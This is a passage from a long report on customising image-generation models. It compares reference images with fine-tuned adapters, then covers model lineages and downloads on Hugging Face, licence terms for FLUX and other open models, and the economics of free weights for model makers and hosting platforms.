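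In *MultiBanana* (2025), every model got worse as the number of references grew. The open model DreamOmni2 fell almost to the lowest possible score for matching the references and following instructions, but its pictures still looked good, so a customer who checked only visual quality would have missed the failure. Newer models do better, but *MDMR-Bench* (2026) still found errors when models had to combine elements from different pictures. Over three runs of 101 cases, Nano Banana Pro averaged 86.2%, Nano Banana 2 85.0% and Seedream 4.0 83.2%. Most of the benchmark uses only two references per picture. The cheapest models may struggle more. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* describes Nano Banana 2 Lite as not optimised for multiple references.

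Choosing the right reference images may help more than adding more of them. Since November 2026, Astria's customers have been able to label each image as a front, back, side, detail or logo view, and the service leaves out back views when the prompt specifies the front.

### Style across a long series

A style is harder to specify with one picture, because a single picture doesn't show which features belong to the style and which to the subject. Training on ten pictures of different subjects in the same style makes the distinction clearer.

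The platform Runware makes a similar argument for the style training it launched in 2026. In *Introducing Style LoRA Training on Runware*, Nicoll says that a model interprets a reference image afresh for each picture, while an adapter applies the same style reliably across hundreds. Customers can also change an adapter's strength, combine it with others and download the file. Nicoll recommends references for one-off jobs and for customers with fewer than ten pictures. The post gives examples but no measurements, and Runware sells the training it describes. Its sample run cost only $0.63, which would lower the break-even number from 106 to 37 at the image prices used in the first calculation.

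*AnyStyle* (2026) offers some independent support for putting style into weights. Without a style adapter, the base model produced pictures in noticeably different styles from the same prompt, but with the adapter, the style stayed consistent across different subjects. However, no customer has to train this adapter, because it is shared and learns to copy the style of any reference image. In a study with 70 people, *AnyStyle* was the most popular of the style-reference methods tested. A per-customer adapter might still do better over a long series, but neither source tested that.

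For recurring characters, companies that sell these tools also base their advice on the number of pictures needed. invideo's *LoRA fine-tuning vs reference sheets for AI character consistency* (2026) recommends a sheet of reference views for short films and a LoRA for hundreds of scenes or many future projects. Describing a character only in words is less reliable. IMG.LY's *GenAI Benchmarks* tested 26 models on drawing the same described character in three scenes, and all of them changed something, such as the face or the outfit.

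### The fashion product TEXTUR 1

Black Forest Labs' *How FLUX holds a garment's detail* (2026) announced TEXTUR 1, a product that makes fashion pictures for customers who find general models too inaccurate. Graswald AI sells the product, which uses FLUX 3 Image. Black Forest Labs says its engineers did custom work with Graswald's fashion team so that logos, graphics and fabric match the real garment.

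In blind comparisons with models including Nano Banana 2.1, Seedream 5.5, Muse Image and GPT Image, evaluators preferred TEXTUR 1 in 69% of cases. They preferred it for accuracy in 68% and for detail in 70%. These are the company's own figures, and the announcement doesn't give the number of evaluators or garments. The announcement is a customer story and includes praise for the results from staff at G-STAR, Lyle & Scott and PUMA.

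If the figures are right, general models still lose product details that fashion brands care about. The figures are weaker evidence that each brand needs its own model, because Graswald sells the same product to all of them. The announcement also doesn't specify whether the engineers' "custom work" changed any weights. The companies next plan to feed each brand's approvals, rejections and retouches back into the model so that it gradually learns that brand's standards, which would be closer to per-customer tuning.

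Black Forest Labs closed its earlier self-service tuning in October 2025. But it is also building a platform where companies in other industries can customise its models themselves, so it seems to expect some demand to remain. The argument that fine-tuning will disappear probably goes too far, though it describes well what has happened to small jobs with a single subject.

### Which method suits which task

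For a catalogue of one product, reference images are the sensible first choice. Two hundred pictures cost $3 in FLUX 3.1's fast mode, and the shoe company can start immediately. It could also compare the methods by making twenty pictures from references and twenty with an Astria model, for about $2.60 including training. Astria's $5 minimum payment would raise the initial expense. If the pictures made from references keep showing the wrong sole, the company should use the adapter.

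The best remaining use for a per-customer adapter is keeping a house style consistent across hundreds of pictures. The company needs at least ten good examples, and an adapter is easier to justify if the company will use the style again next season.

Reference images are usually enough for one portrait or a few. Training on the person is the better choice for a long series, repeated edits or small faces in wide scenes, though Phota's results suggest that the result of that training could be a profile that works with several models instead of a LoRA. References are safer than stacked adapters for putting several people or products in one picture, but the number of references should stay small.

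Companies that must keep images of unreleased products on their own machines can either fine-tune FLUX 3 Image Klein or give it reference images, since its weights are open. A specialised product like TEXTUR 1 may be worth paying for if customers return goods because an image showed the wrong weave or logo, but a brand should first test it on its own garments.

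## Who fills the open model libraries, and on what terms

Anyone who wants to adapt FLUX 3 Image Klein can download it from Hugging Face, the largest public model library, which held 1.86 million models of all kinds in 2025. Companies such as Black Forest Labs and Alibaba supply the well-known base models, and individuals and small groups supply much of the rest. Downloading a model is usually free, but its licence determines whether the shoe company may use it for a catalogue and whether a platform may charge for tuning it.

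### What a library holds

A base model often comes in several versions. Besides the base and distilled versions of FLUX 3 Image Klein, Black Forest Labs released compressed copies of it. Other people then add models derived from the base model, which are of four kinds:

- **Full fine-tunes** are complete new sets of weights, like those that DreamBooth produces.
- **Adapters** contain only corrections to the base model's weights.
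- **Merges** blend two or more models. In the simplest form, each new matrix is W = λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the matching matrices of the two parents and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the mix.
- **Quantized versions** store the same weights less precisely to save memory. At one byte per weight instead of two, FLUX 3 Image Klein shrinks to 5.6 gigabytes.

On Hugging Face, the person who uploads a model names its parent in a tag. For a fine-tune, the tag is "base_model:finetune:" followed by the parent's name. If the shoe company published its adapter, a similar tag would link it to the FLUX model it was trained on. A merge can have several parents.

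Users need to know an adapter's base model to use it, so they soon complain if the tag naming that model is missing. A full fine-tune or a quantized copy works without the original model, so its origin is easier to lose track of.

### The family trees of 1.86 million models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to draw family trees for all of Hugging Face. They collected the tags and other structured data for every public model, plus about 1.25 million model cards, the pages where uploaders describe their models. One tree, for a language model from IBM, had 147 members in five generations. The IBM model had eighteen direct descendants, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized versions, and only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own. Some lines in other families ran to nearly 40 generations.

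The model with the most direct descendants was an image model, FLUX.1-dev. According to its Hugging Face page, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 dev*, visitors must share their contact details and accept a non-commercial licence before they can download it, but these conditions evidently did not deter the people who make adapters.

The number of descendants is a poor measure of use, because an adapter that nobody else ever downloads counts as much as a popular one. Image adapters are cheap to make, which favours a model like FLUX.1-dev in the ranking. The trees include only relationships that uploaders recorded and treat different sizes of the same model as unrelated. The ranking is more than a year old, and Black Forest Labs now advises against using FLUX.1 for new projects.

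Derived models come with less documentation than the parent models they are based on. A parent's model card was about twice as long on average, and about 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Someone who downloads an adapter may therefore learn very little about the images it was trained on.

### Whose models people download

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, looked at downloads instead, using Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors worked at Hugging Face. The team counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total. Paid annotators recorded details such as purpose and training method for the 200 most downloaded models of each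 week. These 2,875 different models accounted for about half of all downloads.

In this smaller sample, image generation accounted for 27.9% of downloads in 2023 and 23.0% in 2025. Diffusion models of all kinds rose from 0.1% of downloads in the period up to 2022 to 20.0% in 2023, after the release of Stable Diffusion, and stayed close to that level. Models supplied by companies fell from 69.2% of downloads in the period up to 2022 to 37.0% in 2025, while those supplied by individual users rose from 16.5% to 38.7%.

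To measure how far a few suppliers dominate, Longpre and colleagues use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities also use. It is the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, H is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. It would be 0.25 with four equal firms, 0.52 with one firm at 70% and three at 10%, and 1 with a monopoly. Squaring the shares makes the largest firms count most, so a thousand tiny newcomers barely affect H unless they take share from the leaders.

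For developers, the index was around 0.3 or higher in 2021, when Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. It then fell, especially in early 2024, as thousands of people published their own adapters and fine-tunes, and began to rise again in 2025. The developer ranking for models created between August 2024 and August 2025 gives a rough recent estimate of 0.05, the same as for a market with about 20 equal firms. The squared shares of the top ten developers add up to 0.046, and the rest, with at most 2.2% each, can add no more than about 0.010.

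This estimate credits each download to whoever uploaded the file, but many uploaders did not train the models they share. Three groups that convert other people's models into convenient formats, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together had more than 22% of recent downloads. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% and mainly serves people who run language models on their own computers. For image models, comfy matters more because it prepares files for ComfyUI, a program for generating images and video. It had 5.4% of downloads, including 1.2% from a single package of text encoders for FLUX.

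Adapter publishers also rank high. The accounts strangerzonehf, alvdansen and Shakker-Labs, all known mainly for image adapters, together had 9.0% of recent downloads, nearly twice the share of Alibaba's Qwen. Crediting each download to the maker of the original base model would probably make the market look more concentrated.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. Some software repeatedly downloads old models without anyone using them, so for many results Longpre and colleagues count only downloads within a year of a model's creation on the site. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, still came second among the "new" models, with 2.4% of downloads, presumably because somebody had uploaded it again. Download counts are also a poor guide to use on cloud platforms, because a platform can download FLUX once and generate millions of pictures with it. That download counts the same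 as one by a hobbyist who never opens the file.

Both studies cover only Hugging Face, so they leave out Civitai, where many image adapters are published, and the private adapters that customers keep on platforms.

### The Chinese share

Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads for models created in the year to August 2025, and American developers had 15.8%. Longpre and colleagues describe this as the first time China had overtaken the United States. The figures cover all types of model, and the study gives no separate national shares for image models. The Chinese total is a poor guide to image models because DeepSeek and Qwen, both best known for language models, accounted for 14.2 of the 17.1 percentage points.

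The totals also depend on whether downloads count for the uploader or for the maker of the base model. When comfy repackages Wan 2.1, a Chinese video model, the downloads count for comfy as the uploader. Germany had only 0.4% of recent downloads by uploader, but it is one of the prominent countries when downloads count for base model makers, probably because so many image adapters build on FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs.

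Other evidence makes clear that Chinese base models are established in this business, but it doesn't show their share of it. When Black Forest Labs compared FLUX 3 Image Klein with other open models in October 2026, the rivals it named were Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 and Krea 2, from the American company Krea. Black Forest Labs' own model came first in these internal tests. Astria and fal both sell tuning of Alibaba's image models.

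### Open weights, open source and free commercial use

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of "open source", requires a model's makers to release the weights, give sufficiently detailed information about the training data, and let everyone use the model for any purpose. People often use the term more loosely for any model that can be downloaded.

FLUX.2-dev has open weights but is not open source. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* records that users must accept conditions before downloading the weights, that the licence is non-commercial, and that no list of data sources could be found. Black Forest Labs publishes summaries of its training data, which reveal less than a list of sources would, and disclosures for Californian and EU law.

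The smaller version of FLUX.2 klein, with 4 billion weights, is released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use without a fee or approval. invideo's *Open Source Image Models* (2026) therefore calls it "fully open". But Apache 2.0 does not require the model maker to reveal anything about the training data, so the licence alone does not make the model open source under the stricter definition.

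Few well-known image models meet that definition. Stable Diffusion came fairly close in 2022, because its makers named LAION, a public list of captioned web images, as the source of its training data. But its licence forbids some uses, so it fails the requirement that people can use it for any purpose.

Longpre and colleagues found that, across all types of model, those with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in the period up to 2022 to 39% in 2025. Models whose makers did not disclose the data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%, overtaking the disclosed group for the first time. Some of this shift probably comes from people downloading different kinds of models, rather than from individual makers becoming more secretive. In the earlier period, about three quarters of downloads were for text encoders such as Google's BERT, small models that analyse text, and their share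 has since fallen sharply.

### Four types of licence

The licences for open image models fall into four main types, which differ in whether a platform may sell tuning and in what applies to the finished adapter:

| Licence type | Example | May a platform sell tuning? | What applies to the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | FLUX.2 klein, 4 billion weights | Yes | Its maker can choose the terms but has to keep the original notices |
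| Non-commercial | FLUX.2 klein, 9 billion weights | Only under a separate agreement | The base model's restrictions |
| Free below a revenue limit | Krea 2 | Above the limit, only with an enterprise licence | The same revenue limit |
| Use restrictions | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | The list of forbidden uses |

Permissive licences are the simplest for everyone who uses or builds on a model. Alibaba released the first Qwen-Image under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, so any platform could sell fine-tuning of that model without asking Alibaba for permission. Later versions may come with different terms.

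Krea allows free commercial use of Krea 2 only below a revenue limit, and larger companies need an enterprise licence before using it commercially. Stability AI introduced a similar rule in 2024, with a limit of $1 million a year. The shoe company might well be under such a limit, but a platform the size of fal would be far above it.

Stable Diffusion's original licence lets a platform host the model for paying customers. Anyone who distributes a modified version must also pass on the licence's list of forbidden uses, which includes harming minors.

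Non-commercial licenses need the closest reading because they cover so many FLUX models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* excludes any use that brings in direct or indirect payment, and specifically excludes fine-tuning other models for commercial use. A business may still test the model outside production, so the shoe company could train a trial adapter to see whether it renders the shoe's sole accurately.

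It is less clear whether the company could then put the pictures in its catalogue. The licence allows people to use generated images for any purpose, including commercial ones, but it does not allow them to run the model for "revenue-generating activity". A picture that someone made as a hobby could presumably end up in a catalogue, but running the model to produce the catalogue seems to require a commercial licence. Descriptions of this rule differ. invideo says the images can be used commercially but commercial deployment needs a paid licence, which fits the licence's wording well. SceneWorks' *flux2 klein 9b mlx*, a compressed copy of the larger FLUX.2 klein for Apple computers, comes with a notice that treats the generated images as non-commercial.

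SceneWorks also lets people download its copy without first accepting the licence on screen. That does not seem to break Black Forest Labs' terms, which allow non-commercial redistribution with a copy of the licence and an attribution notice. But Black Forest Labs no longer learns who has the model.

Other makers offer fewer options. According to invideo, the weights of Ideogram 4 are non-commercial whatever the user's revenue.

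### Selling tuning on a non-commercial model

Black Forest Labs sells commercial licences for its non-commercial models. In September 2025, its *Overview & Pricing* (2025) listed a standard licence at $999 a month for up to 100,000 images, plus one cent for each further image. A company that makes 200 images a month would therefore pay almost $5 per image, compared with about one cent for a company that makes 100,000.

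The standard licence is meant for companies that build the model into their own product. Black Forest Labs' *EU Developer Terms of Service* allow them to fine-tune the model, but the *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) prohibit them from reselling the model or its derivatives, or offering either through an API. Licensees must also report how many images they generate, and either filter out unlawful content or review images before passing them on.

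A selfie app like Lensa could probably work within these terms, because its users receive only portraits. Replicate's service would not fit, because it gives customers API access and lets them download their adapters. A platform like that needs its own agreement with Black Forest Labs. Invoke, which sells image-generation software, had one for an earlier model, FLUX dev. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* (2025) let commercial subscribers use the model, but only through Invoke's hosted service.

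These terms also limit where a customer can use an adapter. Suppose the shoe company trains one for the larger FLUX.2 klein on a licensed platform and downloads the file. It could use the adapter on another platform that has its own agreement. To make catalogue pictures on its own computer, it would probably need the $999 licence, because the platform's agreement is unlikely to cover that use. It would need no further permission if it used the smaller version, which is under Apache 2.0.

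FLUX 3 Image Klein has a new free licence, the FLUX Kommunity License. Black Forest Labs also sells commercial licences for the model, which suggests that the free one does not cover every business. A company that wants to train the model should check the terms first.

### Who owns the adapter?

In the FLUX non-commercial licence, Black Forest Labs claims no ownership of generated images, but the licence has no matching clause for adapters. It counts every fine-tuned version as a "Derivative" and applies the base model's restrictions to it, even when someone else creates it on the user's behalf. That wording would cover an adapter that a platform trains for the shoe company. Black Forest Labs also reserves all rights it does not expressly grant.

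Owning an adapter may matter less than having the right to keep using it. Black Forest Labs can end the non-commercial licence at any time by giving notice, and users then have to stop using both their adapters and the base model. Under the paid EU terms, a licensee has to delete its adapters when the licence ends, and Black Forest Labs can order their deletion earlier. The shoe company could therefore own its adapter but have no right to run it. It would not have this problem with a model licensed under Apache 2.0, which grants permanent rights as long as the user follows its conditions.

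Closed services can have surprising terms too. invideo reports that Recraft, an image service, owns the pictures that customers generate on its free plan.

### When the label is looser than the licence

Many uploaders give a derived model a different licence from its parent's. Laufer and colleagues compared the licence tags in 320,065 parent–child pairs and found that 14.98%, or about 48,000, differed. They then ranked the 20 most common licences to best fit the direction of the changes, and 84% of the changes ran down the ranking. Licences with restrictions are mostly near the top, including two from the Stable Diffusion family. Apache 2.0 and several Creative Commons licences are further down. For example, descendants of Google's language model Gemma often carry Apache 2.0 or the similarly permissive MIT licence, neither of which contains Gemma's use restrictions.

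Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. But some uploaders may have picked a familiar licence without reading the parent model's. The 48,000 licence changes are not necessarily all violations, because some licences allow different terms for derived models. The 20 licences exclude Black Forest Labs' own, so the ordering does not show whether FLUX adapters follow the same pattern.

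Longpre and colleagues found that access was becoming more restrictive, which seems to contradict this. Models that users can download only after accepting conditions made up 3.6% of downloads in 2025, up from almost none in the period up to 2022. But Longpre and colleagues tracked downloads over time, while Laufer and colleagues compared parent models with the models adapted from them. Both findings can be right if the makers of base models are tightening their terms and the people who adapt those models are ignoring them. Longpre and colleagues also found that the share of downloads going to models with no documented licence rose from 17.3% to 31.2%, which leaves users with even less information about the terms of use.

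Under the FLUX non-commercial licence, Black Forest Labs directly grants anyone who receives a derived model the right to use it on the original terms, even if the model carries a looser label. If the shoe company finds a lighting-style adapter labelled Apache 2.0 for FLUX.1-dev, it still needs a commercial licence for the base model before using the adapter in its catalogue.

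## Who earns the money when the base model is free

A platform that fine-tunes the smaller FLUX.2 klein pays for processors but owes Black Forest Labs nothing. Black Forest Labs paid to train the model, and other companies can charge for running and adapting it. A simple economic model helps explain when a developer would accept this, and why companies that use its work might want to pay even if they don't have to.

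### A game between a maker and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, describe the business as a game with two players. One is the model maker. The other is a specialist, a company that adapts the base model for one market and sells the result, as Graswald does with FLUX for fashion pictures. The game has three steps:

1. The players agree on d, the maker's share of the revenue. The specialist keeps 1 − d.
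2. The maker trains a base model of quality a₀ at its own expense.
3. The specialist improves the model to quality a₁, also at its own expense, and the two divide the revenue.

Suppose that revenue equals the final quality a₁, the maker's cost is a₀² and the specialist's cost is 2(a₁ − a₀)². Both costs grow with the square of the improvement, so each further improvement costs more than the last. An improvement of a given size costs the specialist twice what it would cost a maker starting from zero.

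It is easiest to start with the last step. The base model already exists by then, so the specialist picks the a₁ that maximises its own profit:

(1 − d)a₁ − 2(a₁ − a₀)²

A little more quality brings in revenue at a rate of 1 − d and adds costs at a rate of 4(a₁ − a₀). The specialist stops where the two are equal, so it adds (1 − d)/4 to the quality, however good the base is. The maker can predict this. More base quality earns it d and costs 2a₀, so it chooses a₀ = d/2. Putting both choices into the profits gives:

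- maker's profit = d/4
- specialist's profit = (1 + 2d − 3d²)/8

| Maker's share d | Base quality a₀ | Added by the specialist | Revenue a₁ | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The specialist earns the most, 1/6, when it gives a third of the revenue to the maker of the base model, and only 1/8 when it gives nothing. The payment gives the maker a reason to build a better base model, so a specialist free to set the terms would still pay. It could give up as much as two thirds of the revenue and be no worse off than if it paid nothing.

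This result depends on the costs. Laufer and colleagues show that if the specialist can improve the model at least as cheaply as the maker, its best offer is zero. The result may not fully apply to the shoe company, even though a training run for about $2 probably does more for its catalogue than a great deal of extra base training. The game assumes that a specialist can also build a product from nothing, which is how it earns 1/8 in the first row, but an adapter can't generate images without a base model. Someone who depends on adapters therefore has more reason to want a good base than the table suggests.

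When d = 0, the base model's maker invests nothing, because it would bear the whole cost and get none of the revenue. Free base models still exist, and some are very good, so the money for them must come from outside this game.

### Contributors, free-riders and abstainers

Laufer and colleagues call a specialist a contributor if it joins the deal and improves the model before selling it, a free-rider if it joins but sells the model unchanged, and an abstainer if it stays out. A free-rider may still pay the maker its agreed share.

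Two questions about a specialist that has not yet improved anything mostly settle which group it belongs to:

| Does its share of the revenue cover its fixed costs? | Would a small improvement earn more than it costs? | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Contributor |
| Yes | No | Free-rider |
| No | Yes | Contributor or abstainer |
| No | No | Abstainer |

In the third row, selling the model unchanged would lose money, and the specialist has to work out whether any amount of improvement would make it profitable.

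A platform that only hosts the standard version of FLUX.2 is a free-rider, while Graswald is a contributor. A publisher of anatomy textbooks might abstain if even a tuned model misplaced too many bones. In the worked example, a specialist that keeps any share of the revenue always contributes, because the first small improvement costs almost nothing.

### What the game leaves out

Most specialists find a base model after its release, when paying for it can no longer improve it and can only help fund the next one. Suppose a maker has already released a model of quality 1/6, the level it would choose in return for a third of the revenue. A specialist that paid that share would earn 1/6, while one that paid nothing would earn 7/24, nearly twice as much.

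Even that is difficult when many specialists use the same base. Laufer and colleagues also model this case, giving each specialist its own share and making the maker's investment depend on all the shares together. With the costs from the worked example, a₀ is half the sum of the shares. If specialists set their own shares, a specialist does best by paying nothing when the others' shares already add up to one half. A better base would benefit all of them, so each would prefer the others to pay for it.

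The game also has only one maker and no separate platform. If there were two makers, a specialist that disliked one maker's terms could adapt the other's model, which would limit the share either maker could demand. In practice, a platform may collect the customer's money, pay the maker a fee and keep the rest, so three companies divide the revenue instead of two.

### What pays for free weights

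Reputation is one possible reward. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, let the maker choose how open to be, from ω = 0 (no release) to ω = 1 (everything public, with no restrictions on use). Its income is then

(εω + d(1 − ω)) × revenue

where ε is the value of the reputation it gains. As the maker opens the model, it gives up its share of the revenue and gets reputation instead. It also saves on hosting, because users of an open model run it themselves.

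If we add this to the worked example but leave out the extra costs in their version, a fully open maker with ε = 1/3 would invest as much as one that received a third of the revenue, and the specialist would keep all the revenue and earn 7/24. Any outside reward that grows in the same way with the quality of the finished product would have this effect, whether it comes from reputation, sales of another product or a government.

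Makers of strong models need such rewards less. Qiu and colleagues find that a maker is generally more likely to keep a better base model closed, because subscriptions and licences bring in enough money without anyone else's improvements. They cite Google, which releases weaker open models alongside strong closed ones, and find that open models tend to match closed ones from an earlier period. FLUX fits this pattern. In Black Forest Labs' internal tests, the open FLUX 3 Image Klein scored higher than FLUX.2 Pro, a closed model from the previous generation. Seven weeks later, the company released the stronger FLUX 3.1 Image, which it charges for per image.

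A maker can also release weights and then charge for running them, as Alibaba does with its Qwen models. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, ask how open such a maker should be if it expects a rival. Their model has two periods. In the first, a business customer adapts the maker's model and gains experience with it. In the second, a rival offers another model and the customer chooses between them. Openness makes the first model cheaper to adapt, but the published tools and documentation also make it easier to switch to the rival. The customer stays if

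k × Q₁ ≥ η₁

Here Q₁ is how much the customer has adapted and used the model, k is how far that experience lowers the cost of continuing with it, and η₁ is openness. The maker's best strategy depends on k. The figures below apply the formulas to one of the paper's own examples, in which openness can be anything from 0 to 1.5 and the first-period fee is either 2.5 or 0.5:

| k | Strategy | Fee | Openness | Does the customer stay? | Maker's profit |
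|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | No | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Yes | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Yes | 9.0 |

When experience matters little, the maker opens the whole model, charges a high fee while it can and accepts that the customer will leave. When experience matters more, the maker keeps the fee high but publishes less of the model to keep switching difficult. When experience matters most, the maker charges a low fee, which encourages so much use that the customer stays even though the model is quite open.

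Small customers of image platforms are probably near the Harvest end. The shoe company has only one adapter and a few prompts for FLUX, and it could train a replacement adapter on another model within an hour. An agency with hundreds of adapters would lose more by switching.

The fee in this model is for the maker's own hosted service, and the formulas leave out other companies that host the same weights. Apache 2.0 lets anyone host them, which makes a high fee hard to sustain. The three strategies therefore apply better to base models whose licence bars other companies from hosting them.

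Laws that require openness can also have an unwanted effect. If a law forced the maker in the last row to open everything, it could no longer keep the customer, so it would switch to Harvest and charge five times as much. The customer's first-period adaptation would then fall from 5.1 to 3.1. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the early loss outweighs the later benefit of adapting the rival's model more easily.

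Governments can also help pay for free models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes Chinese support for AI through state-guided investment funds, public spending on computing infrastructure, and vouchers that lower the price of computing, data and model services for some firms. This support helps explain how Chinese companies can afford free releases, but not why they choose to make them. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) suggests that open models may help Chinese firms compete under trade restrictions. It also suggests that Meta has treated advanced AI as a tool for its other businesses. A company like that can benefit from cheap AI even if it earns nothing from the model.

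Government vouchers for model services may leave customers paying more than before, even after the voucher is deducted. Xu and colleagues find that a subsidy for using models can lead a maker to switch from Dominate to Defend and raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

### What Black Forest Labs gives away and sells

Black Forest Labs combines free weights with hosting, licences and custom work:

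| Offer | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for any use | FLUX.2 klein, 4 billion weights | Free |
| Weights for non-commercial use | FLUX.1-dev | Free, or $999 a month for commercial use (September 2025) |
| Hosting of an open model | FLUX 3 Image Klein | From 0.9 cents an image |
| Hosting of a closed model | FLUX 3.1 Image | 1.5 or 3 cents an image |
| Custom models built with its engineers | Work on a customer's own products or style | By negotiation |

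Black Forest Labs also sells access to models that people can download, because many customers don't want to run a model themselves. Its *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* explains that the price per image on the company's own service includes commercial rights. A business can therefore buy images one at a time instead of paying the monthly licence fee to run the larger FLUX.2 klein on its own computers.

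*The AI startup that has quietly become one of Europe's most valuable* (Lazarus, 2026) quotes co-founder Andreas Blattmann calling open source "just a very good way of extending a funnel". Developers try a model for free, and a large company that wants it in a product has to buy a licence. Rombach, the other founder interviewed, said income was split roughly equally between usage-based products and enterprise licences. The company did not disclose its total revenue.

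Black Forest Labs' largest known contract is with Meta. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Pay $140 Million to Use Black Forest Labs AI* (2025) cites an unnamed person familiar with the deal, who said Meta would pay $35 million in the first year and $105 million in the second. Sacra's *Black Forest Labs* puts the total value of the company's contracts, including those with Adobe, Canva and Snap, at about $300 million, and estimates annualised revenue of $96 million in August 2025. On those figures, Meta accounts for nearly half the contract value.

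Selling images one at a time brings in much less from a typical customer. Black Forest Labs' *How Envato Built Its Creative AI Engine on FLUX* (2026) reports that Envato, a stock-image company, had made more than 51 million images with FLUX. At 1 to 3 cents each, those would come to between $510,000 and about $1.5 million, although a customer this large may well have negotiated a different price. Envato first tried FLUX on another company's platform, then moved to Black Forest Labs, which offered early access to new models and private endpoints. So a platform can introduce customers to a model and later lose them to the model's maker. The case is weaker evidence that free weights lead to paying customers, because Envato may have tested paid versions of FLUX.

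Investors have probably paid for some of the free models as well. movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) reports that Black Forest Labs has raised more than $450 million since its launch in August 2024. That is several times Sacra's estimate of the company's annual revenue in 2025.

The company also publicly gives political reasons for openness. In a speech included in Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), Rombach said that open models let businesses build their own AI systems instead of renting them from a handful of companies. He argued that openness supports transparency, competition and strategic independence. He may well believe this, but it also suits a company with about 90 employees that competes with some of the largest companies in the world. These reasons don't explain why the strongest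 FLUX models are closed. The company keeps them closed because it needs something better to sell to people who have tried the free version.

### Do platforms end up with the profit?

Free weights would seem to move profit from the companies that make models to the platforms that host them. If good weights are free to host, platforms don't have to pay the maker. The maker can sell hosting too, but it can't charge more than other platforms if their service is just as good, and it can't lock customers in if they can take their adapters elsewhere.

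The companies' valuations seem to support this. Investors valued fal at $16 billion in November 2026, almost five times the $3.25 billion at which they valued Black Forest Labs in its December 2025 funding round. But the valuations are eleven months apart, and fal also runs paid models from many makers and earns much of its revenue from video.

The weights are free to host only in some cases. The argument works well for the smaller FLUX.2 klein. Black Forest Labs charged from 1.4 cents an image at launch, and Prodia has since offered the model for 0.3 cents, almost 80% less. For the larger version, a platform needs the maker's permission. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-9B / LICENSE.md* says that commercial use may require "a fee, royalty or other revenue share", which is what d stands for in the game. Modular's FLUX.2 prices include such a fee. The maker therefore still gets a share from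 some platforms, and its closed models are not free to host.

Platforms look fairly similar from outside. Particle.news' *Black Forest Labs Debuts FLUX.2, Advanced Image Models With Open Weights* names seven that offered FLUX.2 models, including fal, Replicate, Cloudflare and Together AI. But if customers don't care which platform they use, each has to match the cheapest. Prices then fall towards the cost of running the model, and most of the benefit goes to customers. The argument explains why a model's maker might lose its profit, but platforms can keep that profit only if customers have a reason to choose one over another.

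The platforms differ in speed, in how busy they keep their processors and in which models they offer. For example, Black Forest Labs says its video model FLUX 3 Max is available on fal but not through Black Forest Labs' own service. Here the two companies are partners, and fal offers a model that its rivals may lack.

Research on language models suggests that customers switch models less readily than price differences would suggest. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that many users keep paying several times the price of an open model, which it treats as evidence of substantial switching costs. Some customers also need a supplier they can hold responsible if something goes wrong, which a downloaded model doesn't provide. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1, the use of both open and closed models grew. Some American firms, however,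 moved work to Chinese models to save money, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a study of one marketplace in which the shares of open and closed models changed with their relative prices and abilities. Customers for image models may behave differently, but a business that has built one into its software faces similar work if it switches.

Adapter files are easy to move, but the right to use them commercially may not move with them. A user in the Hugging Face discussion *Commercial usage enquiry* quoted Replicate's 2024 terms for FLUX.1, which allowed commercial use of pictures made on Replicate but not of those made at home with the downloaded weights. Such terms favour platforms over customers who want to run the model themselves, but they don't tie customers to a single platform.

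A small customer has little need to move its adapter, because training a new one elsewhere costs about $2. A large customer may have thousands of adapters and software that depends on one platform's API, so moving would cost it much more. This gives the platform some power over prices, but large customers can also negotiate, or may deal directly with the model's maker, as Envato did.

The claim is therefore about half right. Makers earn little when other companies host their permissively licensed models, but much of the money they forgo probably goes to customers through lower prices. When a model needs a commercial licence, its maker and the platform share the revenue. Measuring the split properly would require profit figures, but the evidence on fal and Black Forest Labs consists only of reported revenue, contracts and valuations.

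### Dependence on the next free release

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the maker can't take the files back, but it can keep the next model closed. Xu and colleagues describe how Meta made the weights of its Llama language models widely available through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. OpenAI moved partly in the other direction, adding open models in August 2025 while keeping its main ones closed.

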